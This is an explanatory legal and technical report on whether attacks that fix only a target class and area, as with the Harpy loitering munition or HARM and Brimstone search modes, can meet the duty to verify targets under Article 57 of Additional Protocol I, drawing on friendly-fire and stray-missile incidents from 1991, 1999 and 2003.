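# Can an attacker who sets only a target class and an area meet the legal duty of precaution?

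## What does the law require before an attack?

In a class-and-area attack, people set the kind of target, the place and the time, and the weapon finds and strikes the individual target. For example, a crew might launch a munition to destroy hostile air-defence radars within a set area. At launch, nobody knows which radar it will hit, or whether it will hit one at all. The munition flies to the area, detects radio emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile signals and dives on a match without further human confirmation. Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy works this way. It is a loitering munition, which means it can wait over an area and search for a target before it strikes.

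The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, governs how the parties to a war may fight. It requires the people behind an attack to check what they are attacking and to spare civilians. Lawyers and governments disagree about how far anyone can do that when no person chose the target.

A missile that a pilot fires at a radar already found by reconnaissance differs from the Harpy. It may also home on the radar's emissions, but only to improve its aim. Because people identified that radar and approved the strike before launch, Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, finds that the weapon does not select a target. But if the crew widens the settings so that the seeker may attack any radar of a given class within a search area, the same missile comes closer to selecting its own target, as the Harpy does.

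Decision-support software only advises a human and applies no force itself. Project Maven, a US Department of Defense programme, runs computer vision over video and satellite images and labels objects for analysts. Israel's Habsora system reportedly cross-checks phone, image and location data and flags possible targets. At least one human decision comes between such a tool's output and a strike, and the person who makes it has a particular candidate target to examine. Sari acknowledges that this person may do little more than confirm the output, but they have the opportunity to check it.

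An autonomous weapon system, by contrast, selects and engages targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that prepared the first drafts of much of this law, draws the same boundary. Its October 2025 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, excludes both decision-support tools and weapons that only lock on to a pre-defined target. The paper also notes that armed forces typically use autonomous weapon systems against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where no civilians are present, and almost always with a human supervisor who can step in. The crew's radar box fits that pattern in its type of target, but it has no such supervisor.

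### Lawful targets

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. Article 49(1) defines "attacks" as acts of violence against the adversary, in offence or in defence. Article 52(2) limits attacks on objects to military objectives. An object qualifies only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and its total or partial destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time.

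An air-defence radar passes the first test by its nature. A warehouse passes only if the enemy uses it or intends to use it for military ends, or if its location matters militarily. For every object, the second test depends on the circumstances at the time. A burnt-out tank, for example, is still military by nature, but it fails the second test because destroying it again gives no military advantage.

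The Protocol also requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one (Article 50(1)). Article 52(3) sets a narrower rule for objects. If an attacker doubts whether something normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, school or place of worship, is serving military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. Inside the radar box, this presumption covers a civilian weather radar but may not cover an emitter of wholly unknown type. States disagree about how much doubt triggers these rules.

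Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks. An attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, if it uses a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one, or if it uses a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Random fire into the box would be unlawful. The target profile, the stored pattern against which the weapon compares what it senses, distinguishes the crew's attack from random fire, so the quality of that profile affects whether the attack is lawful.

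### The precautions in Article 57

Article 57 opens with a general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects. Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, argues that this duty has legal force of its own, although many readers treat it as a preamble. His reason is that it governs "military operations" and so covers troop movements and manoeuvres that are not yet attacks. On that reading, the duty already applies while the munition's operators are moving into position.

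Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), anyone who plans an attack or decides on one must "do everything feasible to verify" four things about the "objectives to be attacked": that they are neither civilians nor civilian objects, that they have no special protection (as a hospital does), that they are military objectives under Article 52(2), and that nothing else in the Protocol forbids attacking them. Sari considers this order illogical because the Protocol defines civilians and civilian objects by exclusion. He would first ask whether the person or object is a military objective, and then whether some rule still protects it.

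The text prescribes no method. In practice, someone has to collect information, test its reliability and apply the legal definition to it. Sari adds a further step, confirming that the weapon will strike the same thing that passed the check. An attack that specifies only a target class and an area puts that step in question. The central dispute about these weapons is whether "objectives to be attacked" means individual objects.

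Mere suspicion does not satisfy the duty. Quéguiner gives the example of Iraq in 2003, where US forces attacked buildings because they believed senior Iraqi figures were inside, relying on intercepted satellite-phone signals to locate them. A signal gives the position of a phone, but the owner may have changed phones. Quéguiner concludes that the techniques appear to have fallen short, but accepts that reliable ones might have met the duty. An attacker may therefore use a signal as evidence of what is at its source, if the inference is sound.

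Article 57(2)(a)(ii) requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing means and methods to avoid, and in any event minimise, incidental harm to civilians. These choices include the timing of an attack and the angle of approach. The Allies bombed factories in occupied Europe when the workers were away. In the 1991 Gulf War, pilots were advised to attack urban bridges lengthwise, so that a bomb that fell short or long would land in the river and not on housing. The radar crew's corresponding choices are where to draw the box, at what hours to search it and how long to let the munition fly.

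The choice of weapon is more contested. Some writers hold that the law leaves it to the attacker, subject only to proportionality. Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a State need not buy the most precise weapons on the market but must use those it already has where practically possible. If he is right, a crew cannot choose a munition that is given only a target class and an area merely for convenience when it also has one with a video link and a human who confirms the target.

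Article 57(2)(a)(iii) also requires proportionality. Planners must refrain from launching an attack that may be expected to cause incidental civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". This comparison is hard even for a known target, and it is harder when nobody knows which radar the munition will hit or what is next to it.

Under Article 57(2)(b), attackers must cancel an attack, or at least suspend it, once it is clear that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The paragraph names no addressee. The British delegation, which proposed the impersonal wording, wanted it to bind every commander with the authority to stop an attack, including those in the rear with better intelligence. Quéguiner gives two cases from NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia:

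- On 14 April, after several strikes on a convoy, planners began to doubt that it was military. They paused for more than 20 minutes, sent a slower aircraft to look, and called off all further attacks when it reported civilian vehicles among the military ones.
- A pilot who had already released a guided weapon at a radar noticed a church close by and steered the weapon into some woods.

Both corrections depended on a person who was still watching and could still intervene. After activation, when the weapon can select and strike a target without further human action, the crew in the radar case may be unable to see the target or call the munition back.

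Article 57(2)(c) requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect the civilian population, "unless circumstances do not permit". Surprise often matters against air defences, so this exception will frequently apply to radar hunting. An attacker could give a general warning that a certain zone is dangerous, but that would not make the zone a target. During the 2006 war in Lebanon, Israel's justice minister reportedly declared that anyone still in the south after the warnings could count as a Hezbollah supporter. Quéguiner calls this position legally untenable, and a UN commission of inquiry confirmed that an attacker still owes its full duties to people who stay behind.

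Finally, when several military objectives offer a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack would endanger civilians least. Suppose the box contains one radar in a field and another beside a block of flats. A pilot who knows both locations can compare them, but the crew can do so only through whatever order of preference it gave the munition in advance.

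### What "feasible" means

Much of Article 57 depends on the word "feasible", which the Protocol does not define. States defined it in declarations when they joined. *Italian Statements* (2010), which reproduces Italy's declarations on ratification, gives the usual formula: "practicable or practically possible taking into account all circumstances ruling at the time", including both humanitarian and military considerations. Germany, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom made similar declarations. When the United Kingdom signed the Protocol, its definition covered all the circumstances at the time of the attack, expressly including those relevant to the success of military operations. Critics objected that the reference to military success seemed to let military interests override humanitarian ones. The United Kingdom added humanitarian considerations when it ratified.

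Algeria's declaration, as published by the UN's intellectual property agency (WIPO), refers to the "information and means available at the time". This wording rules out judging an attacker with hindsight. It also means that the duty requires more of a well-equipped force than of a poorly equipped one.

The ICRC's online casebook lists factors that may affect what is feasible in practice, including the urgency of destroying the target, the accuracy and range of the available weapons, the proximity of civilians, and the safety of the attacker's own forces. It adds that the extra protection for those forces has to be in proportion to the extra risk for civilians. All of these factors apply to the radar box. Sending an aircraft to look at each radar first would expose its crew to the air defences that the munition is meant to destroy. An attacker may take that danger into account, but it carries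 less weight if a satellite or an unmanned aircraft could inspect the radars instead.

The law is unsettled on whether a State must improve its ability to verify targets. Quéguiner argues that the duty to verify does not oblige anyone to own modern reconnaissance equipment, and requires only that an attacker make systematic use of the best means reasonably available. The legal scholar Kimberley Trapp, whom Sari cites, derives from the same duty an obligation on States to develop such capabilities in line with their resources. Quéguiner's narrower view fits the text better, since "feasible" refers to the circumstances at the time. Attackers are still constrained under that view, because Article 57(2)(a)(ii) applies to their choice of munition, including the choice of one that makes later checks impossible because it has no data link.

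### A duty of conduct

The duty to verify requires a certain effort, and the drafting history shows that States intended this. In 1973 the ICRC offered governments two versions, under which those who plan or decide upon an attack either "shall ensure" or "shall take all reasonable steps to ensure" that the objectives are duly identified as military. When a committee of the Diplomatic Conference debated the article in February 1975, the United Kingdom supported the second version because the first implied an absolute obligation, which it thought unrealistic. Belgium drew on the civil-law distinction between obligations as to means and obligations as to result, and classed precautions as obligations as to means. Finland preferred "shall ensure" because it protected civilians better, but conceded that it might cause practical difficulties. The phrase "everything feasible" in the final text is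 a compromise between the two versions.

A strike on a civilian radar does not by itself prove a breach. According to Quéguiner, the State is responsible for negligent acts but not for mistakes that happen despite all feasible precautions. Conversely, a crew that skipped a feasible check has breached the duty even if the munition happened to hit a genuine air-defence radar.

The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 campaign for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal thought that if precautions had worked in a very high percentage of cases, a small number of failures need not show that they were generally inadequate. Quéguiner agrees, but adds that each incident still needs its own review and that an attacker whose precautions have failed must adjust them to prevent a repetition. These requirements should matter a great deal for automated weapons. Every munition that carries a faulty target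 profile has the same fault, so a second error of the same kind is difficult to excuse.

### Whom the duty binds, and where

The duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference, Switzerland and Austria argued that only the higher levels of command could realistically fulfil it. According to Sari, most States now take a broader view. Switzerland withdrew its reservation on the point in 2005. The British military manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to individual soldiers who open fire on their own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack proceeds. Under that test, the officer who sets the area and hours of the attack is bound, but a crew member who launches at a fixed time with fixed settings may not be.

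As a treaty, the Protocol binds only the States that have joined it. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Germany joined in 1991 and France in 2001. The United Kingdom joined in 1998. Israel and Turkey, both leading makers of loitering munitions, have not joined, and neither have India and Azerbaijan, which have bought Israeli ones. The United States signed in 1977 but never ratified.

These States are still subject to customary law, the unwritten rules that arise from the general practice of States. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law sets out the precautions in attack in Rules 15 to 21. Rule 16 is the duty to verify, which the study also applies to civil wars. Quéguiner thinks the Protocol codified a duty that already existed in 1977, although the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol had called the requirement new. The substance of the duty is also part of American doctrine. The Department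 of Defense's Law of War Manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of information about a potential target as the first of its feasible precautions.

However, the customary rule, Rule 16, refers to "targets", while the Protocol refers to "objectives to be attacked". An argument that rests on the treaty's exact wording therefore carries less weight against Israel or the United States than against France.

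The rules also depend on where the attack takes place. Under Article 49(3), this part of the Protocol covers any warfare on land, at sea or in the air that may affect civilians or civilian objects on land, and all attacks from the sea or the air against objectives on land. It does not otherwise change the law of naval and air warfare. For military operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses. The drafters kept the word "reasonable" here, though they dropped it from the duty to verify. Quéguiner believes that customary law demands more detailed precautions in those settings, but does not set them out. A crew that sets a target area crossing a coastline could thus face two standards in one flight. The full list in Article 57 would apply to a radar on a headland, and the shorter formula, with whatever customary law adds, would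 apply to a radar on a warship far out at sea.

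## How do these weapons find and choose a target?

Whether the crew with the radar box can meet these duties depends on what it settles before launch and what it leaves to the munition. Weapons differ a good deal in how much they leave to the crew. Most public information about them comes from manufacturers, who have an interest in making their products sound capable. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) collects such material on 24 loitering munitions. It describes its entries as indicative, because a munition may have automatic functions that no armed force has put into service. According to *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), it is unclear whether anyone has fielded even the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

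### The Harpy, step by step

Before a Harpy is launched from a canister on a truck or ship, people choose hostile air-defence radars as the target class, assemble a library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The crew programs the area to search but does not need to know where any radar is, which Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) advertises as an advantage. Earlier IAI material, quoted by Sari and by Watts and Bode, describes the flight after launch. The munition flies to the area without further guidance from the crew and circles there while its seeker, a radio receiver, searches for emissions. When a signal matches the library, the munition dives, but if the radar stops transmitting before impact, the munition breaks off the attack and resumes circling.

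The comparison with the library works because types of radar differ in the frequencies, intervals and patterns of their pulses. A library entry records such values, and the match has to allow some tolerance around them. A tight tolerance means the munition will miss a hostile radar whose operators have changed its settings, while a loose one means it may accept a radar of another type. IAI's *HARPY* (2025), a sales brochure, lists wide radio-frequency coverage among the munition's strengths. Wide coverage lets the seeker pick up more kinds of hostile radar, but also more civilian and friendly ones, so the munition relies more on the library to tell them apart.

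The weapon automatically aborts its attack only if the radar stops transmitting, because the seeker then has no signal to home on. An ambulance that stopped beside the radar during the dive would not trigger the abort, because the seeker's radio receiver cannot detect the vehicle. The radar's operators can save themselves by switching the radar off, provided they realise in time that they are under attack.

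In 2016, IAI first showed a newer version, the Harpy NG, whose seeker covers more frequencies. According to Watts and Bode, an operator can designate a target for it and program it to either attack a secondary target or ditch in a set area if it does not find the first. They also record that IAI developed a data link that lets an operator designate targets remotely. A crew with that link would have more control after launch than the crew in the radar box example.

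### Firing a missile at a radar, or at a sector

The HARM (High-Speed Anti-Radiation Missile) is a supersonic American missile that aircraft fire at air-defence radars. It homes on emissions as the Harpy does, but it cannot wait for them. Parsch (2002), in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles*, describes three ways of using it:

- **Target of opportunity.** The missile's own seeker detects a radar while the missile is still on the aircraft. The crew can fire once the emission has proved to be a threat.
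- **Self-protect.** The aircraft's warning receiver detects a radar. A launch computer then picks the target, passes the data to the missile and launches it.
- **Pre-briefed.** The crew launches the missile on a high arc towards a known threat up to 150 km away. The seeker locks on when it comes within range and detects the emission.

The War Zone's *How Ukraine Could've Quickly Put AGM-88 Anti-Radiation Missiles To Use* cautions that not every version may offer all three modes. In self-protect mode, software can pick the individual target even though a pilot fires the missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *AGM-88*, the launch computer ranks the threats and displays them to the aircrew. The crew therefore has some chance to follow what the computer is doing, but little time to do so when the aircraft is under threat.

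HARM's pre-briefed mode can be used against a radar that reconnaissance has located or against any radar of a given class in a sector. According to the US Navy training text *HARM Missile*, this mode sends the missile to the vicinity of "known or expected targets", and an expected target is one that nobody has located yet. A shot at expected targets resembles a very short Harpy mission. The settings for each shot therefore matter more than the weapon's name.

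An antiradiation missile fired at a known radar can still go to the wrong place. The US armed services acknowledge in *Multiservice Procedures for Antiradiation Missile Employment in a Joint Environment* (2002) that these missiles cannot be steered after launch, may not home in on the original target, and cannot tell friend from foe. The services therefore treat the launching aircraft's detection equipment and its human operator as key to avoiding strikes on their own side.

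Switching off a radar stops a Harpy's attack but may not stop a HARM's. If the HARM's seeker has already locked on, the missile keeps flying towards the target by inertial navigation, though less accurately. If the seeker has not locked on, the missile destroys itself, which avoids an unguided impact among friendly forces.

The missile's successor, the AARGM, also carries a small radar as a second seeker, with software that recognises targets from the echoes. Parsch expects this to let it strike the vehicle that controls a radar site as well as the emitter. According to the US Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) in *AARGM*, aircrew can also define zones where the missile may hit and zones it must avoid. A crew that knows a hospital's position could use an avoidance zone to keep the missile away from it, even if something there is emitting.

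### Adding a camera and an operator

IAI's Harop looks much like the Harpy and can also stay in the air for up to nine hours. It flies to a holding area without guidance, but from there an operator directs it to the target area, watches its video and selects a target. The munition then tracks and dives on the target, though the operator can still call off the attack. In *HAROP*, IAI's American partner, Palladyne AI, markets it for searching a designated area without prior intelligence and attacking targets such as command posts, supply depots and tanks.

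A Harop crew may thus know as little at launch as a Harpy crew does, but with the Harop a person later looks at one particular object and decides to attack it. Some analysts nevertheless describe the Harop as able to home on radars with no human intervention. That is hard to reconcile with the equipment that Watts and Bode list for it, which includes cameras but no radio seeker. Most loitering munitions on the market are also advertised as requiring an operator to authorise the strike, and the Harpy is the well-known exception.

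The Mini Harpy combines the two approaches. IAI announced it in February 2019 with both a radio seeker and a camera. IAI's Boaz Levy said it was for use against targets that "blink" for a few seconds at a time. Lappin's *IAI announces new Mini Harpy loitering munition* reports the company's statement that operators keep control until the last moment and can stop an attack at any stage. In this mode, the crew programs a loitering area and the operator takes over for the search. When the radio seeker detects an emitter, it can cue the camera so that the operator can inspect the source before approving the strike.

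The camera lets the operator see whether the emitter stands in a field or a car park and whether anyone is near it, which the Harpy's receiver cannot detect. IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), another brochure, presents the human operator as a way "to avoid collateral damage". But IAI's product page also offers fully autonomous operation, which makes the operator optional.

Accounts differ on how far that option extends. According to one press report cited by Watts and Bode, the munition attacks autonomously only when the target is emitting, and a human guides it against anything silent. IAI's brochure advertises automatic search and engagement of stationary and moving targets "of all types". If the brochure is accurate, the Mini Harpy can also attack based on its camera image alone, and recognizing a target in an image is much harder than matching a radar signal.

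### Recognising a target from an image

Britain's Brimstone missile, designed for Cold War attacks on armoured formations, has used images in this way since 2005, although its images come from radar. The seeker sweeps the ground ahead in strips with very short radio waves and builds a detailed picture from the echoes. Recognition software then checks the picture for vehicles of the right kind, which do not need to be transmitting anything.

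CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes two modes for the original Brimstone missile. In direct mode, the pilot designates the target before releasing the missile. In indirect mode, the missile searches a pre-programmed "kill box" and strikes vehicles it identifies there. According to the Royal Air Force description in Think Defence's *Brimstone is a potent and precision-guided anti-armour missile*, crews use the indirect mode when they cannot see the targets or their positions from the aircraft.

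*The Royal Air Force's New Precision Strike Weapon* (Mulholland, 2006), a briefing by a squadron weapons leader, lists the data for such a shot: a target position, the distances at which the search starts and stops, a self-destruct distance and an attack mode. The missile flies to the start-search point, then examines the ground until it acquires a target or reaches the end of the search. The self-destruct setting limits how far it can travel if it finds nothing.

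The attack mode determines how several missiles divide the targets. In a point attack, they all search the same area. In an area attack, which uses three to twelve missiles, each calculates a different search area from the target position, the number of missiles and the order of release. In a column attack, each missile engages a vehicle at a set position in the line. The crew may in effect order a strike on the third vehicle in a column without knowing which vehicle that will be. If a civilian lorry has joined the convoy, its safety depends on whether the software leaves it out of the count.

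The RAF later asked for a laser seeker, and a version with one entered service in 2008. With laser guidance, someone keeps a beam on the chosen target and the missile follows the reflection. MBDA's *2023 BRIMSTONE datasheet* (2025) still lists a fire-and-forget mode against several targets at once, and two modes that use the laser. As with HARM, a crew can use the same missile to attack either a vehicle that a person has picked or a class of vehicle in an area.

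The SPICE-250, a winged bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, uses an electro-optical sensor. In 2019, Rafael announced that it had added automatic target recognition based on deep learning, in which software derives recognition rules from many examples. According to AIN's *Spice 250 Gets AI Update* (2019), the pilot assigns a target type and releases the bomb, which flies most of the way by inertial navigation. Near the target, it switches to recognition and compares what its sensor detects with the stored characteristics. FlightGlobal's *Rafael's latest Spice missile identifies its target using artificial intelligence* reports that Rafael intended this mainly for moving targets, which may have left their last known position by the time the bomb arrives.

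People prepare the bomb by loading three-dimensional models of the target. Gideon Weiss, a Rafael executive, told the website SD Québec that the algorithm processes whatever data people give it, and that recognition becomes more robust the more closely the data represent the real target. The bomb also separates the convoy of interest from other vehicles that it has "learned" to ignore. The quality of the profile therefore depends on the examples used, including those of civilian vehicles that the bomb is likely to encounter.

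According to Rafael's press release, reproduced in EDR Magazine's *Rafael unveils new artificial intelligence and deep learning technologies in SPICE 250*, the learning takes place before the strike, so the target profile is fixed when the bomb is released. Sari worries about a weapon that could adjust its own profile in flight, because this would blur the line between applying a human decision about lawful targets and making a new one. Even if the bomb's profile is fixed, nobody has written it out feature by feature, as an engineer can with a radar's frequencies, so it is harder for a commander to know what the software is responding to.

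In its standard use, the SPICE-250 does not carry out a class-and-area attack, because the pilot also assigns a particular target to each bomb. In a newer, powered version, automated mission planning can set the target type and location instead, according to Defense Advancement's *Rafael Extends SPICE 250 Air-to-surface Munition Range with New Turbojet Engine*. Rafael has also said that the weapon might later select a secondary target automatically, and leaves the use of that feature to each customer's policy and rules of engagement. Sari builds on this to imagine a weapon that searches an area for both air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns, ranks what it finds and divides the attack among them. Such a weapon would go well beyond the standard use Rafael describes, but it would not need a new kind of sensor.

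### Signals and shapes

An air-defence radar is a military objective because it finds aircraft for the enemy to shoot down, and it has to transmit to find them. A Harpy therefore detects the activity that makes the radar worth attacking. The signal also shows that the radar is working at that moment, because a wrecked radar cannot transmit. A burnt-out tank, by contrast, may still look like a working one.

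A vehicle's shape is weaker evidence. A tank is a target because it can fight, and its outline only indicates that it probably can. The outline stays the same after the crew has abandoned the tank or the attacker's own side has captured it. Shape is even less reliable for less distinctive vehicles, such as a mobile rocket launcher, which is built much like a lorry and may be hard to distinguish from one under a tarpaulin. Sari therefore describes the features used in image recognition as proxies, and points out that the weapon is only as reliable as the connection between the proxy and the legally relevant fact.

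However, a radar signal indicates the type of radar but not who owns it. In the 1991 Gulf War, both Iraq and the coalition had SA-6 and Hawk air-defence systems. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that few frequencies suit radar, so friendly, enemy and neutral emissions can look alike, and that the overlap grows as more emitters come into use. A match with the library may therefore establish that an emitter is an SA-6 radar without showing whether it belongs to the enemy.

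People have to supply the missing fact through their choice of area. If the crew knows that only the enemy operates that type of radar in the area, a match there is good evidence of a hostile radar. To help crews know this, planners tell them where friendly emitters are. If an ally moves its own SA-6 battery into the area, a match is no longer good evidence of a hostile radar, even though the munition has not changed. The library and the map must both be correct, and either can go out of date.

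Updating the library also takes work. Technicians tuned the seekers of the first HARMs to particular threats at a depot, so each base had to keep a selection of missiles. Crews could reprogram the memory of later versions in the field, which lets an armed force add a new hostile radar quickly, or remove an entry that turns out to resemble a civilian radar.

### How much ground the weapon searches

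The number of objects that a weapon meets depends on the area its sensor covers. As a first approximation:

swept area = speed × time × sensor width

A munition that flies at 150 km/h for 2 hours with a sensor that covers a strip 2 km wide sweeps 150 × 2 × 2 = 600 km². These figures are illustrative, but modest for a weapon like the Harpy. The defence writer Kelsey Atherton, whom Sari cites, says it can search for 2.5 hours, and Palladyne AI's *HARPY* advertises missions of up to nine hours. If a munition on a nine-hour mission first flew 200 km to its area at 150 km/h, it would have more than seven and a half hours left to search, and with the same 2 km strip would sweep about 2,300 km².

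The crew can confine the munition to a smaller box, but the munition will then cross the same ground repeatedly. In a box of 10 km by 10 km, a sweep of 600 km² amounts to six passes, one every 20 minutes. Each pass may encounter something new, such as a vehicle that has driven in or a radar that someone has switched on. A smaller box limits where the munition can strike, but the crew also has to limit how long it searches to limit what it encounters.

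The result is very different for a fast missile such as HARM. At its listed speed of 2,280 km/h, it would fly 48 km in about 76 seconds and its full 150 km in about four minutes. If its seeker searched a strip 2 km wide for the whole 48 km, it would sweep 96 km². A missile that began searching a strip of the same width 5 km before the aim point, as Brimstone's start-search setting allows in principle, would sweep 10 km².

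If there were one civilian object per 50 km² that the weapon could mistake for its target, the loitering munition would meet 12 in 600 km². The missile that searched for 48 km would meet about two, and the one that searched for 5 km would probably meet none. The crew's information is also less out of date after a short flight. A car at 60 km/h moves little more than a kilometre in 76 seconds, but 120 km in two hours. What the crew knew about traffic at launch will therefore still be roughly true when the missile arrives, but may be worthless by the end of a long search.

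The type of sensor affects both the area a weapon searches and the number of objects it must sort through. A radio seeker can detect a powerful transmitter from far away, so its strip may be much wider than 2 km, and doubling the width doubles the area. But it responds only to things that transmit, whereas a weapon that recognises shapes has to sort through every vehicle it passes. At five vehicles per square kilometre, 600 km² contains 3,000 vehicles, nearly all civilian in most places, while the same area might hold only a handful of radars. Even a low error rate could then produce several wrong matches among the vehicles. A long search for vehicles by shape therefore needs a far more accurate target profile than a long search for radars, and a more accurate one than a short search for vehicles in a column that someone has just seen.

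The table sets out how each system divides the work in the modes described by its makers and users.

| Weapon and mode | What people fix | What they leave to the weapon | Who or what picks the individual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM, at a located radar | The radar, its signal and its position | Locking on and homing | People, before launch |
| HARM, at expected radars in a sector | Types of radar, sector, moment of launch | Finding a matching emitter and homing on it | The missile |
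| Harpy | Signal library, certainty of match, loitering area | Search, comparison, dive, abort if the signal stops | The munition |
| Harop | Holding area before launch; the target during flight | Flight to the area, tracking and dive | The operator, from video |
| Mini Harpy, with operator | Signal library and area; approval during flight | Detecting emitters and cueing the camera | The operator, after a cue |
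| Mini Harpy, autonomous | Target profiles and area | Search, recognition and attack | The munition |
| Brimstone, direct or laser-guided | The vehicle or other target | Homing on the target | People, by sight or laser |
| Brimstone, area search | Vehicle profile, search limits, attack mode, self-destruct distance | Finding and classifying vehicles, homing | The missile |
| SPICE-250, standard use | Target type, target models, a target for each bomb | Navigation, recognition near the target, homing | The pilot or mission planners |

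## What has happened when they were used?

The best-documented errors involve anti-radiation missiles that hit the attacker's own forces or landed in a friendly country. These errors show how identification can fail, though friendly fire is not in itself a breach of Article 57, which protects civilians. In several cases, people had chosen a particular radar before launch and the missile went somewhere else. The evidence on loitering munitions is weaker, because outsiders can seldom tell whether an operator or the munition selected the target.

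### Missiles that found the wrong radar

US forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs in the 1991 Gulf War. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991), at least four apparently "flexed" on the way to Iraqi targets, meaning their seekers changed frequency and picked up American radars. HARMs hit two American ground positions, killing a Marine and injuring three other people. In two other incidents, HARMs exploded near US warships but hurt nobody.

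Any checks the crews had made concerned the Iraqi radars. Once a seeker had switched to another frequency, the missile attacked whatever emitter it could find, much as a Harpy is designed to do. The failure was in the step Sari adds to the duty to verify, which is to confirm that the weapon will strike the same thing that was checked. A crew that knows its seeker can switch frequencies therefore has to ask what else is transmitting within the missile's reach, even when it is firing at a radar whose location is already known.

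Four errors in 1,000 shots is a rate of 0.4 per cent, but that figure is a minimum. The Pentagon learned of these cases because the victims were American. If a HARM hit a civilian radar in Iraq, the people there would not have reported it to the Pentagon.

Even the count of friendly-fire incidents may be incomplete, because the magazine's list of HARM cases omits one from the same war. The War Zone's *The Time A F-4G Wild Weasel's Anti-Radiation Missile Blew Apart A B-52's Tail* describes how a HARM fired by an American F-4G locked on to a radar in the tail of a US B-52 bomber. Accounts differ on whether that radar aimed the tail guns or warned of incoming missiles. Some people claim that the F-4G's crew mistook the bomber's emissions for a hostile radar, although The War Zone thinks there was a real threat on the ground. If the crew did make that mistake, a rule requiring a human to confirm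 the signal would not have prevented the hit.

People who look at a target directly also make mistakes. In the worst air-to-ground incident of the war, two American A-10 pilots were confident they were over the Iraqi column they had been sent to attack. They fired Maverick missiles in daylight at British armoured vehicles, killing nine soldiers and wounding eleven. The coalition had fitted vehicles with fluorescent orange panels and infrared beacons to prevent such errors, but the Pentagon later judged its identification measures "only marginally effective". A seeker that detects only radio emissions cannot detect such markings. Comparisons between a weapon's target selection and a human's should use the real error rate of pilots under pressure.

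During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, two identification systems failed in the same encounter. On 24 March, the radar of a US Patriot air-defence battery locked on to an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a HARM at the battery. US Central Command, quoted in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, said that the missile damaged the radar and that there were no reports of US casualties. Central Command opened an investigation to identify changes in procedure.

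Philip Coyle, a former head of testing at the Pentagon, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* that the pilot probably knew a missile radar was tracking him but may have taken it for an Iraqi one, and that he "did the right thing". The pilot had better evidence than a signal library could give him, since the radar was preparing an attack on his own aircraft, but he had only moments to act on it, and the radar was American.

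The day before the battery's mistake, a Patriot had shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and about a week and a half later another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. No Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the batteries never had any reason to fire at an aeroplane. Commanders knew that one class of target, enemy aircraft, was empty across the whole theatre, but they did not operate the batteries accordingly. The same could happen to the crew with the radar box if, for example, headquarters learned that the enemy had withdrawn its radars from the area and nobody changed the munition's settings.

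When the Los Angeles Times published its account, investigators had not yet established whether people or machines were at fault. The general in charge of US missile defence said it might be both. Coyle expected the investigators to look at the Patriot's automated mode, in which the radar can lock on to a target without an operator intervening. Joseph Cirincione, who had led a congressional assessment of the Patriot after 1991, argued that the army should have stopped using the system after the first loss until it understood the cause. Quéguiner similarly argues that an attacker whose precautions have failed must adjust them before the next attack.

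### When the radar goes silent

Radar crews learn quickly that transmitting is dangerous. According to Lambeth, an American air-power analyst, the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War used surprise and deception to make Iraqi batteries switch on their radars. Its sensors detected nearly 100 emissions in the first four hours, and its aircraft fired more than 500 HARM anti-radar missiles in the first 24 hours. By the sixth day, Iraqi radar emissions had fallen by 95 per cent.

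The Yugoslav crews had learned from this. They dispersed their mobile batteries before the first strikes and kept most of their radars off. According to one officer, they transmitted for about 20 seconds at a time and then shut down. At its listed speed of 2,280 km/h, a HARM covers less than 13 km in that time. A HARM fired from further away would still be in flight when the signal stopped, even if the pilot launched it the moment the radar came on.

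NATO fired at least 743 HARMs in 78 days. That is about 18 for each of the estimated 41 fire-control radars of Yugoslavia's SA-3 and SA-6 batteries, though some will have been aimed at other radars. In the final week, NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 mobile SA-6 batteries. The missiles probably also helped by making crews keep their radars off, because a battery cannot guide its own missiles well without its radar. Yugoslav forces reportedly fired more than 800 surface-to-air missiles and brought down two aircraft. Lambeth credits the low losses to jamming, decoys and changed tactics.

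For verification, it matters more where the missiles that destroyed no radar came down, and NATO did not supply that information. One case became public because the missile landed in a neighbouring country's capital. On the evening of 28 April 1999, a HARM wrecked a house in a suburb of Sofia, Bulgaria, about three miles from the city centre. Nobody was hurt. According to CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia*, NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that a pilot had fired in self-defence after a Yugoslav radar locked on to his aircraft, and that the missile strayed after the radar was switched off.

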